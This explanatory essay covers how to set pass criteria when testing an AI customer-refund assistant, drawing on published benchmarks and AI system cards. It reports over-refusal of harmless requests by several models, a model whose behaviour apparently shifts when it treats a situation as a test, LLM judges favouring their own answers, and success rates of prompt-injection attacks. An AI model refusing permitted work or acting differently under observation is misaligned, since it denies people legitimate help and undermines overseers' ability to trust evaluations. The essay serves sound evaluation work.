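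Some apparent failures in such studies may come from flawed questions or answer keys. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave several leading models questions from 15 older benchmarks that researchers considered largely solved, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected faulty answers and discarded questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. They call the resulting benchmarks "platinum", and a reliable model should score 100% on them.

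Researchers reviewed a sample of 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, discarding 26 and correcting the answer to one. This removed about half of the models' apparent errors on the original sample. But every model still made at least one mistake on the remaining 274 problems. The best made only one, a pass rate of 99.6%.

Some of these mistakes followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. When the researchers wrote similar problems whose answer was a prime number, the model made this error 20% of the time. A team that dismissed its last few failures as noise would miss this kind of fault.

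By 2026, simple mistakes had become much rarer. Kim and colleagues tested small models on variants of one grade-school problem, taking each model's most common answer over 16 attempts. They estimated that gpt-oss-20b failed on about one variant in 4,000 and another model on about one in 1,600.

The hardest recent test of simple skills is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which gave 18 models 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in groups of four that test the same skill with different details, and each model tried every task six times. The researchers used these results to estimate how often a model would solve all four tasks in a group four times each, or 16 successes in a row.

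| Model | Single attempt | 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual people working without calculators or other tools also made mistakes. They got the first task in each group right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models.

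Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to mistakes in visual perception. On the groups that test maths and rule-following, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 16 out of 16 in 98.3% of cases. So a shop using one of the best models can expect close to 100% on simple written requests. If customers also send photos of damaged goods, the easy tier needs photos too, and the shop may have to start with a lower standard for those cases.

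A shop that switches to a smaller model or reduces reasoning to save money could lose much of this progress. The last two models in the table, which are small and fast, fail far more often. When the researchers turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its rate of perfect results on the maths and rule-following groups fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The shop should rerun the easy tier after any change to the model or its settings, even if the refund instructions stay the same.

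Wording can also matter. In one group of four spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same task but rarely failed the other three. The shop could write several wordings of each of its most common requests and treat each set as one case, which passes only if the assistant handles every wording correctly.

Claude Opus 5.5 declined 1.6% of attempts at these harmless tasks, and the refusals lowered its 16-out-of-16 rate by 4.4 points. Refusals should also count as failures in the shop's easy tier, because the customer still doesn't get the refund.

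### The argument for a 70% pass rate

Husain and Shankar warn in their hamel.dev guide that a team passing 100% of its tests is probably not challenging its system enough. They suggest that a 70% pass rate may indicate a more meaningful test. This seems to contradict the advice to keep pass rates on regression suites close to 100%.

They are right about tests that a team uses to improve its product. Anthropic likewise says that a suite with a 100% pass rate gives no signal for improvement. It mentions Qodo, a code-review startup that was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. The shop's easy tier has the same limitation, since an assistant that has learned to handle complicated exchanges may score no better on the easy kettle cases.

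However, a 70% pass rate makes faults harder to detect. If each of 300 cases passed 70% of the time, the number of failures would typically vary by about eight either way from one run to the next, so a fault that broke six cases could easily go unnoticed. If each case passed 99.5% of the time, the shop would expect one or two failures, and a fault that broke six more cases would put the version over the limit.

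Husain and Shankar also recommend running regression tests before deploying a change, using a small set of examples, often 100 or more, that covers core features, past bugs and known edge cases. They would run a cheap check on every change even if it always passes. An expensive LLM judge that always passes may need to run only every two weeks, but they would run it before each release if the failure it looks for would be very serious. The 70% figure therefore suits the development set, while the standard close to 100% suits the easy tier.

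Their warning still applies to an easy tier that passes only because its cases check too little. The shop can check for this by breaking the assistant on purpose, for example by making it count one day too many since each purchase. A tier containing only returns of kettles bought nine days ago would still pass, because ten days is also within the 30-day limit. A request made on day 30 would fail because the assistant would count 31 days, so the tier also needs cases like that.

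## Pass criteria for contested cases

A 90% pass mark would be too high for the refund assistant's 100 contested cases, because the reviewers could not reach it themselves. They split three to two on 60 of the cases and four to one on the other 40. A reviewer drawn at random from the panel therefore sides with the majority 60% of the time in the larger group and 80% of the time in the smaller one:

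0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 80% = 68%

This is the human ceiling, the score that people get under the same rule. Version B's 70% is about level with it, and version A's 54% is well below. But these figures only measure how often each version agrees with the majority of reviewers. Version A may have refused many late returns that three of the five reviewers would have granted, and explained each refusal well, while version B may have granted them without mentioning the policy. The shop needs a criterion that reflects what it wants from the assistant when its reviewers disagree.

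### What the human ceiling measures

The 68% figure would be a true upper limit if the shop had asked only one reviewer about each case, picked at random from the five, and scored the assistant against that person's verdict. An assistant that always sided with the majority would then match 68% of the verdicts on average. If each version's matches with the majority are spread evenly over the two kinds of split, B would score about 57% and A about 51%. B's lead shrinks from 16 points to 6 because a version that sides against a narrow majority still agrees with two of the five reviewers.

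When the score is based on the majority verdict, an assistant can beat 68% by always taking the more popular side, which individual reviewers with their own opinions don't do. Luck still limits its score, because a panel of five sometimes favors the less popular view. If informed people split 70 to 30 on every contested case, this assistant would reach 90 out of 100 less than 1% of the time.

A bigger panel would remove most of this luck. With 25 reviewers, the majority would take the more popular view 98% of the time. But 30% of informed people would still disagree with it, so extra votes show which view is more popular without settling the dispute.

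The 68% is slightly too high because each reviewer's own vote counts toward the majority. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing each reviewer with the majority of the others, but the correction fails on cases chosen for being split. If a case divided the panel three to two, setting aside a reviewer from the larger side leaves the other four tied. Setting aside one from the smaller side leaves a three-to-one majority against that reviewer, who therefore always disagrees with it. Excluding ties, the corrected figure for the 100 contested cases is 50%. It would be better to have someone outside the panel judge all 100.

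The correction works well on a set that includes settled items. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors mark five language models' answers to 200 medical questions. On average, each doctor agreed with the majority of the other nine on 88.3% of the answers. The best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the full panel on 87.8%. With a 95% pass mark, both the best judge and the typical doctor would have failed. However, Philipp and colleagues warn that such close figures do not prove that the judge and the doctors are equivalent.

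### Leaving the cases out

The simplest option is to drop the contested cases from the score. Version A then passes 396 of the remaining 400 cases (99%) and version B passes 380 (95%), so A leads by four points instead of tying. This is reasonable if the shop only wants to know how the assistant does on questions with agreed answers.

When Philipp and colleagues calculated the models' accuracy, they treated answers as missing if the doctors reached no majority on them. Their full set has 3,800 questions and 19,000 answers. All ten doctors marked 200 of the questions. Two doctors marked each of the other 3,600, and the tenth doctor added a vote if any of a question's answers still lacked a majority. At first, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers to these 3,600 questions had no majority, and the extra vote resolved 2,537 of them. Across the full set, 374 answers (2.0%) were left without a verdict.

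Dropping so few answers makes little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 66.0% of its answers that had a verdict. Its accuracy would be 64.6% if all 80 of its missing answers were wrong, and 66.7% if they were all right. The shop, however, would be dropping 20% of its cases, so Version A's score on the full set could be anywhere from 79% to 99%, depending on how it handled the dropped requests.

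The 2.0% also understates how often the doctors disagreed. With two possible verdicts, a third vote normally produces a majority, even if informed people are evenly divided. But on 120 answers the extra vote created a tie, presumably because only one of the first two doctors had given a verdict. The shop has five reviewers and two possible verdicts, so the same rule would leave none of its cases unresolved, although 100 are contested.

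Leaving cases out can also hide a change in behaviour. If a new version began to refuse every customer who mentioned a hospital stay, its score would stay the same.

### Scoring against the majority

The shop could keep the majority verdict as the answer key and divide each score by the human ceiling. Version B then gets 70/68, or 103%, and version A gets 54/68, or 79%. This takes little extra work because the votes already exist, and it can give early warning of a problem, such as a new version falling from 70% to 45%, which someone should investigate.

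This score is a poor release gate, though. An assistant can score above 100% by guessing the popular answer, so such a result does not mean that it has better judgement than the reviewers. With only 100 cases, B's 70% is also compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 78%. If the shop reports this score, it should separate 4–1 splits from 3–2 splits, because an assistant that often goes against four reviewers out of five deserves more attention than one that often goes against three.

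### Accepting a range of responses

Another rule is to accept any verdict that at least two of the five reviewers gave. Both verdicts pass on the 60 narrow splits, and only the majority verdict passes on the other 40. If each version's matches with the majority verdict are again spread evenly across the two groups, version A passes about 82 cases and version B passes 88.

Under this rule a typical reviewer scores 92%, so the shop has to work out a new human ceiling. The rule is also lenient, since an assistant that flipped a coin on every case would pass 80% of cases. Responses should therefore also have to be defensible, and people have to read them to judge that.

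Counting votes may not be the best way to find the range, because people often accept a decision they would not have made, as many annotators did in *ToxiREX*. The shop can ask its reviewers which verdict they would choose, then which others they would accept from a colleague. Some cases that split three to two may have two responses that all five reviewers accept.

A range also suits cases where the answer is an amount. If reviewers would refund between 50% and 100% of the price of a damaged lamp, any refund in that range can pass. The range tends to widen as more reviewers join the panel, so a large panel should ignore the most extreme answers.

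### Comparing the spread of verdicts

The shop could also run each case many times and check whether the assistant's verdicts split in the same proportions as the reviewers'. If three of five reviewers would grant a refund and the assistant grants it in 12 of 20 runs, both rates are 60% and the difference is zero. If the assistant grants it every time, the difference is 40 percentage points.

This criterion suits a system meant to predict how a group of people will react, such as a moderation tool that estimates how many users would find a post offensive. It does not suit a refund assistant, because two customers with the same story would get different answers by luck. The criterion also needs more votes, because if three reviewers out of five grant a refund, the true share among informed people could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

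The criteria can reward quite different behaviour, as three simple ways of deciding the 100 contested cases show:

| How the assistant decides | Matches the majority | Falls within the range | Average distance from the reviewers' spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the majority's side | 100% | 100% | 32 points |
| Copies a randomly chosen reviewer | 68% | 92% | 0 points |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 80% | 18 points |

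An assistant that reproduces the panel's disagreement perfectly scores only 68% when graded against the majority answer. If the grade instead measures how closely the spread of answers matches the panel's, an assistant that always gives the majority answer scores worse than a coin flip.

### Requiring good conduct

Reviewers who disagree about whether to refund a customer may still agree on how the assistant should handle the request. It could ask for missing information, explain that opinions differ, or refer the case to staff. The pass criterion then applies to these actions instead of the final decision.

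Asking the customer a question makes sense if the answer could settle the case. The shop can check this by showing the reviewers the late coat return again with a hospital letter attached. If all five would now grant the refund, the assistant should ask whether the customer has such a letter. If they still disagree, asking for one would only delay the decision.

Explaining that opinions differ is more useful when an assistant gives advice than when it makes decisions. A customer who wants to return a coat needs a decision, and it helps them little to learn that the shop's staff disagree. But an assistant for the staff could usefully tell a clerk that the policy allows either decision and summarise the reasons for each.

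Transferring cases to people is safe but takes a lot of staff time. If 9% of 100,000 requests are contested and the assistant transfers all of them, staff will receive 9,000 cases. If it also transfers 5% of 90,000 easy requests, they will receive another 4,500. An assistant that transferred everything would fully meet this criterion, so the shop should count unnecessary transfers as failures in the easy tier.

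Models may also fail to abstain when they cannot decide. Philipp and colleagues let both doctors and LLM judges abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median doctor abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine LLM judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and the two that agreed best with the doctors never abstained. The two smallest models abstained more often, but one of them abstained less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The judges were fairly small models with little or no reasoning, and they were marking answers instead of serving customers, so a current assistant may behave differently. The results are still a reason for the shop to check which cases an assistant passes on as well as how many.

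Reviewers also have to agree on whether a response meets the conduct criterion. The HealthBench doctors often disagreed on whether responses met their criteria. A criterion like "asked for evidence before deciding" is easier to judge than "handled the request with care".

### Comparing versions without a pass rate

The shop can also compare the old and new versions on contested cases instead of scoring each response. Reviewers read both responses to each request in random order, without knowing which version produced which. They choose the better one, or neither, and write down why. Suppose most reviewers prefer the new version's response on 40 cases and the old version's on 25, with no preference on the other 35. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence that the new version is better.

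People should make these comparisons, because LLM judges are weak on split cases and may favour their own answers. In the German study, four of five models rated their own answers higher than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. A judge built on the same model as the new version might favour that version too.

Anthropic compares models in a similar way on requests that fall into grey areas of its usage policy, using tests it calls ambiguous-context evaluations. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a report on the models' abilities and safety, has a section on these tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the method in more detail. Anthropic collected about 700 exchanges, each with one request and one reply. An internal tool summarised and analysed the replies, and people then reviewed the findings for patterns and for problems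 to fix before release. Anthropic described how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 without giving a pass rate.

Opus 4.6 directed people to authoritative sources more often than Opus 4.5 did, and was more cautious when a request had a legitimate use but its wording suggested bad intent. In one exchange, Opus 4.5 took a question to be about emergency medicine and answered it, while Opus 4.6 refused, although the information is standard in emergency training. But Opus 4.6 was also more likely to take a technical question at face value and answer before asking what the information was for. A single score for caution could have hidden both changes, because one would have offset the other. Anthropic responded to some of these patterns, particularly the handling of technical questions, by changing its chatbot's standing instructions.

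Close reading can also reveal problems that nobody wrote a criterion for. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, 98% of its responses were appropriate, up from 78% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's experts still found new faults that the automated grading had missed, such as late or missing referrals to crisis services.

A written comparison is harder for outsiders to check than a score. The Opus 4.6 card does not give the number of replies that showed each pattern, so readers cannot tell whether a difference appeared in 10 exchanges or 200. Comparing each model with the one before it can also miss a gradual change over several releases. The shop can avoid both problems by counting how often each pattern occurs and keeping one old version as a fixed baseline.

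Starting with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic's system cards group results by type of harm instead of type of test, which gives ambiguous requests less space of their own. Anthropic's policy experts still read the ambiguous exchanges but discuss them together with the other results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 keep this arrangement. The newer format makes it easier to see how a model behaves on one subject across several kinds of test, but readers often cannot tell which findings come from ambiguous requests and which from clearly harmful ones.

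Some themes in these discussions are contested. Anthropic says, for example, that it is particularly hard to distinguish advice that reduces the harm of illegal drugs from advice that enables their use. Opus 4.8 still tended to give specific advice when it judged that the person would take the drug anyway.

### The floor

People who disagree about the best response can still agree that a particular response is unacceptable. Some of the shop's five reviewers would refund the coat and others would refuse, but all would object if the assistant told the customer her refund was on its way without issuing one. The shop treats this response as the floor for the case and checks for it separately, to the same standard as a clearly bad case, so a good score on the other contested cases cannot make up for it.

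The sorting rule already puts some disputed requests, such as the television refund to a different card, in the clearly bad tier because they mainly test for a serious error. A floor covers contested cases where a serious error is possible but is not the main thing being tested.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in its tests of Fable 5.1. The model sometimes went further into a subject than the reviewers thought ideal, but it declined the most harmful steps. In tests about covert influence campaigns, it helped write ordinary social media messages but would not help disguise the accounts as independent voices. The reviewers could debate how much help with the messages was appropriate while treating help with the disguise as clearly unacceptable.

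Even a unanimous vote by five reviewers is weak support for a rule that can block a release. If 30% of informed people would accept a response, the chance that every reviewer rejects it is 17% with five reviewers but only 0.5% with 15. The shop should therefore ask about ten more people to vote on each proposed floor. Each floor should also describe an action that anyone can check in the conversation or the records. "Says that a refund has been issued when it has not" meets this standard, while "misleads the customer" could restart the original argument.

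A floor can also be too strict. Anthropic grades some of its tests conservatively to see more kinds of possible failure. Many of the Fable 5.1 replies that it flagged for giving practical details about drugs also discouraged people from taking them. Strict grading is useful for finding problems, but if the shop blocked a release over every debatable response, it would be treating its contested cases as clearly bad ones.

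### One late return under three criteria

Suppose three reviewers would refund the coat returned on day 34 and two would refuse. Version B refunds it at once. Version A refuses, explaining that the shop makes exceptions but it cannot grant one without evidence. A third possible response is to ask for a hospital letter and pass the case to staff if the customer has none.

| Response | Matches the majority | Matches at least two reviewers | Asks or passes the case on before deciding |
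|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds at once | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses, with a reason | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Asks for a letter, then passes the case to staff | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Each response passes under at least one of the three criteria and fails under at least one. All meet the minimum standard because none contains false information for the customer.

The third response fails under two of the criteria only because no reviewer proposed it. If the shop showed it to the reviewers, several might prefer it to their own answers, and the case might be less contested than it seemed.

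For this case, the conduct criterion fits the policy best. The shop wants to keep its exception flexible, and a letter could resolve the doubt that divides the reviewers. An immediate refund is kinder to an honest customer, but once people learn that it works, anyone with a late return can claim to have been in hospital. Where no further information would help, the shop can accept any defensible response. It has to choose the criterion before it runs the test, because otherwise someone who prefers version B could pick one under which B's refund passes and version A's refusal fails.

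### Who should settle disputes

One view is that the person responsible for the policy should decide which responses are acceptable and which criterion applies. That person answers for the cost of refunds and for customers' complaints, knows how much the shop loses to fraud, and can make staff follow the same rule as the assistant. Husain and Shankar similarly recommend that a domain expert have the last word. Anthropic's reviews also rely on its own policy experts.

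The other view is that a panel should decide, because one person's habits can easily become the standard. Philipp and colleagues preferred several doctors to a single adjudicator for this reason. A panel may also notice harms that an owner overlooks. For example, a reviewer who has cared for a sick relative may know how hard it is to get a hospital letter in time.

A panel represents a wider group only if its members resemble that group. Most of the doctors in the German study worked in neurology, while the questions came from flashcards for a general medical exam. Philipp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the panel to represent every specialty and that its majority may miss some acceptable interpretations. If the shop's five reviewers all work for the shop, even a unanimous vote does not show that customers would agree. Customers would have a different bias, since they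 benefit from generous refunds.

A panel's total can also hide a division between groups. Suppose all five reviewers from customer service vote to refund the coat and all five from the fraud team vote to refuse. The five-to-five result makes the case look hard to judge, but neither team has any doubt. More votes from the same two teams would not help, because one is thinking about loyal customers and the other about false claims. The shop should record each reviewer's role with their vote so that it can recognise this kind of split.

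For the refund assistant, the owner should have the final say over the criterion, because the shop has to decide how much fraud it will tolerate in order to treat honest customers well. The case for a panel is stronger when a decision affects people who have little influence over the policy and nowhere else to go, as in health advice or the moderation of a large social network. Even for the refund assistant, the panel should decide which cases count as contested and which responses fall below the floor, because an owner who wants to release a new version has an incentive to label an awkward case as contested.

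## Pass criteria for clearly bad cases

The pass criterion for the clearly bad tier is a maximum number of confirmed failures, usually zero. Neither version of the refund assistant meets it, because version A gave one forbidden response in 100 cases and version B gave eight. A percentage would make A's result look harmless, since A passes 99% of both its easy and its clearly bad cases. But its failures on easy cases would annoy a few customers, while its failure on a clearly bad case could reveal someone's home address to a stranger.

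The shop has to define failures precisely before counting them, because an assistant can decline a request and then give away much of what the person wanted. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then gave specific details about how to make the injection safer. The refund assistant might refuse to reveal an address and then mention that the driver left the parcel at the bakery next door. So the grader has to check for disclosures even when the reply opens with a polite refusal. The shop should also decide in advance whether a street name without a number counts as a disclosure. In its newest tests on influence campaigns, Anthropic counts partial help toward a harmful result as a failure.

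### What a run without failures shows

A later version of the assistant that passes all 100 cases may still give forbidden responses, but too rarely for 100 cases to reveal them. If its true failure rate is p, it passes n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A version that fails 1% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of passing all 100.

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a run without failures would happen only 5% of the time:

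(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 cases, p is 2.95%, or about 3%. Any version with a higher failure rate would pass all 100 cases less than one time in 20. This does not mean the new version's rate has a 95% chance of being below 3%, because that chance also depends on how good the shop's versions usually are.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

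If there was one failure, the team finds the failure rate at which the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one add up to 5%.

| Cases | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

To lower the bound to 1%, the shop needs 299 cases with no failures, or 473 with one failure. Lowering it to 0.1% requires 2,995 cases with no failures, about 30 times as many cases as the shop has.

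The bound applies only to dangerous requests. If these make up 1% of the shop's traffic, 100,000 requests include 1,000 of them, and a failure rate of 3% would mean 30 forbidden responses. Passing all 100 cases is good evidence that the new version fails less often than B, which fails 8% of the time, but it doesn't show that forbidden responses will be rare enough for the shop.

Published results with no failures have the same limitation. Anthropic (2026) reports that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests in a test about elections, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote. The upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, which could still mean many harmful replies from a widely used model.

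### What the upper bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent random draws from the situations the claim covers. Handwritten cases are not, so the shop should describe its result as a bound for requests like the ones it wrote. If 90 of the 100 cases are requests for an address and only 10 are attempts to redirect a refund, a run without failures is weak evidence about redirected refunds, because the upper bound on the failure rate for 10 cases is 26%.

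Running one case 100 times does not replace running 100 different cases. Suppose the assistant reveals an address whenever the person claims to be the customer's spouse, and never otherwise, and 3% of dangerous requests include this claim. If the shop picks one dangerous request at random and runs it 100 times, there is a 97% chance that the request doesn't include the claim and the assistant passes every time. If the shop picks 100 requests at random, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them includes it.

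Repeated runs still help find occasional failures. Suppose the shop runs each of its 100 cases ten times and sees no failures. It can then put an upper bound of 3% on the share of situations in which the assistant would fail at least once in ten tries. The upper bound on the failure rate per reply ranges from 0.3%, if every situation carries the same small risk, to 3%, if the assistant always fails in a few situations and never in the rest.

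The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the share of scenarios with at least one success, as one of Anthropic's security tests shows. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan tried to make Fable 5.1 misbehave while the model was operating a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic reports that two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. The two successes were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 14% of scenarios. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.22%. The upper bound on the share of scenarios where 200 attempts would produce at least one success is about 39%.

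The cases also have to resemble the way people use the assistant. In Anthropic's child safety tests, Claude Opus 5 gave a harmless response to every harmful single-message request. But in longer conversations on the subject, tested without the chatbot's standing instructions, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 86% of cases. If fraudsters are likely to keep arguing with the refund assistant, the shop needs test cases in which they argue over several messages.

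Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice.

### Allowing for grader error

The bound of 3% assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the shop records failures at a rate of 0.8p. With no recorded failures in 100 cases, the upper bound on 0.8p is 2.95%, so the upper bound on p is 2.95% / 0.8, or about 3.7%. To lower the bound to 1%, the shop would need 373 cases without a recorded failure instead of 299.

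A weaker grader raises the bound further. The LLM judge in the shop's earlier check caught only four of version B's eight forbidden responses, and at that 50% catch rate the bound would be 5.9%.

The catch rate is uncertain. A judge that caught 32 of 40 known failures could have a true catch rate as low as 64%, which would put the bound at 4.6%.

Conversely, false alarms can fail an assistant that made no mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of good responses would flag at least one response in 99.4% of 100-response runs. A zero-failure rule is therefore workable only if the shop counts only confirmed failures.

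### Where the practice comes from

Manufacturers and their customers have long used similar rules, called acceptance sampling. An inspector who receives 1,000 kettles tests a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defects. Statisticians at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed much of the theory in the 1920s and 1930s, and the US Army used sampling tables based on their work during the Second World War. The US military published MIL-STD-105 in 1950, and the international standard ISO 2859-1 descends from it.

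MIL-STD-105 divided defects into three classes, each of which could have its own limit. A critical defect could injure someone, a major defect would probably make the product fail or become much less useful, and a minor defect would hardly affect its use. Under a common plan, an inspector who tests 80 kettles from a lot of 1,000 accepts the lot with up to five major and seven minor defects, but rejects it for a single critical defect. The shop's tiers are similar, with up to four failures allowed on the easy tier and none on the clearly bad tier.

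MIL-STD-105 also allowed the buyer to make the supplier inspect every unit for critical defects. This was sensible, because a sample of 80 with no critical defects still leaves an upper bound of 3.7% on the rate of such defects. The shop can similarly have code check every refund before paying it.

The analogy has limits, because the shop has to guess what people will ask, while an inspector draws kettles at random from a lot that already exists. A faulty version of the assistant can also make the same mistake with every customer, whereas a faulty kettle usually harms one household. But the shop can repair the assistant for everyone at once.

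A failure rate per attempt can make an assistant look safer than it is, because a fraudster may keep rewording a request until it works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is about 14%. On a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in emails, web pages and other material, Anthropic reports that the chance of an attacker succeeding within 15 attempts was 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, down from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5.

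### Matched harmless cases

An assistant that passed the clearly bad cases by refusing everything would fail the easy tier, but one that refused only requests that look suspicious might pass both. For example, an assistant that turned away anyone who mentioned an address could still grant every kettle refund in the easy tier.

The shop can test for this by writing a harmless case to match each clearly bad one. The two should be as similar as possible, except that the assistant ought to help with the harmless one:

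| Clearly bad case | Matched harmless case |
|---|---|
| Someone who cannot pass the identity check asks where a parcel was delivered | The account holder passes the check and asks the same question |
| A customer wants the refund for a television sent to a different card | A customer mentions having a new card but wants the refund sent to the original one |
| A customer asks for a second refund for the same lamp | A customer who returned two identical lamps asks for the second refund |

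The matched cases need their own limit on over-refusal. The limit doesn't have to be zero, because a customer who is wrongly refused can usually get help from staff. With 100 matched cases and a limit of three wrong refusals, a version that wrongly refuses 1% of such requests would pass 98% of the time, and one that wrongly refuses 8% would pass only about 4% of the time. The shop should report this result separately from the 300 ordinary easy cases, where a few extra refusals would be harder to notice.

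Paul Röttger and colleagues released an early test of this kind, XSTest, in 2023. It contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused many of the safe questions, a fault that a test with only unsafe questions would have missed.

### Anthropic's paired results

Anthropic tests its models on both violating requests, which break its usage policy, and benign requests on similar subjects. In Anthropic's child safety tests published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.95% of violating requests and refused 0.18% of benign ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5 refused fewer benign requests (0.04%) but also responded harmlessly to slightly fewer violating ones (99.88%).

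Recent models had scored almost perfectly on the standard tests in every subject, so Anthropic also built a harder set. It generated 5,000 violating and 5,000 benign prompts for each of 14 policy areas, or 140,000 in total. It then reworded the violating prompts to make their purpose less obvious and added academic framing or long justifications to the benign ones.

| Model | Standard set: harmless responses | Standard set: benign requests refused | Harder set: harmless responses | Harder set: benign requests refused |
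|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 0.68% | 99.18% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 0.83% | 99.28% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 0.09% | 98.40% | 8.50% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 0.26% | 98.62% | 6.01% |

The models differed far more on the benign prompts than on the violating ones. Sonnet 4.5 refused the fewest benign requests on the standard set but the most on the harder one, because it tended to treat a detailed explanation as an attempt to look legitimate. In one prompt, a medical student described a hospital placement, a supervisor and an upcoming presentation before asking about the common symptoms of chemical exposure. Opus 4.6 answered, but Sonnet 4.5 declined and listed the detailed background among its concerns. Honest customers also write long explanations, so the shop should include some in its matched cases.

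Opus 4.6 refused fewer benign requests on the harder set than on the standard one. Anthropic thinks this is because the harder set was only in English and left out explosives, a topic the model was more cautious about. On the standard set, Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of benign requests in English but more than 1% in Arabic and Hindi. Earlier in its training, benign prompts had also shown that it refused too many harmless requests containing images. A shop whose customers write in several languages or send photos of damaged goods should test whether its model refuses harmless requests in those languages or with images.

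With so many prompts, tiny differences can be statistically significant. Opus 4.5's 0.1-point lead on the harder violating requests was significant, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the responses.

More recent results show how instructions can affect both measures. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and several earlier models with and without the standing instructions that it gives its chatbot:

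| Model | No instructions: harmless responses | No instructions: benign requests refused | With instructions: harmless responses | With instructions: benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Anthropic has changed its test set since Opus 4.6, so the two tables are not directly comparable. Without the instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of harmful child safety requests and refused no benign ones. With the instructions, it gave harmless responses to 99.98% of harmful requests and refused 0.17% of benign ones. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

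For all four models, the instructions reduced harmful responses but increased refusals of benign requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a million people ask Fable 5.1 about sensitive subjects and 1,000 of them make harmful requests. The instructions would prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause about 3,400 unnecessary refusals, or roughly 70 refusals for each harmful response prevented. That may be well worth it to prevent advice on weapons, but not to prevent a reply that is only slightly too detailed.

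A new model can also refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, when Anthropic ran 61 harmful and 61 permitted security requests ten times each, Haiku 5.5 refused the harmful requests 84.3% of the time, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with the permitted ones 98.9% of the time, up from 88.7%.

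### The dispute over the zero-failure rule

Critics of the zero-failure rule can point out that it blocks good versions by chance and becomes stricter as the test set grows. The table shows how often a version would pass every case:

| True failure rate | 20 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% | Below 0.01% |
| 3% | 54% | 5% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

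A version that fails once in 1,000 dangerous requests would usually pass a set of 100 cases but would fail a set of 1,000 nearly two thirds of the time. A team that wants to release on schedule therefore has a reason to keep its set small. With only 20 cases, even a version that fails 3% of the time would pass more often than not.

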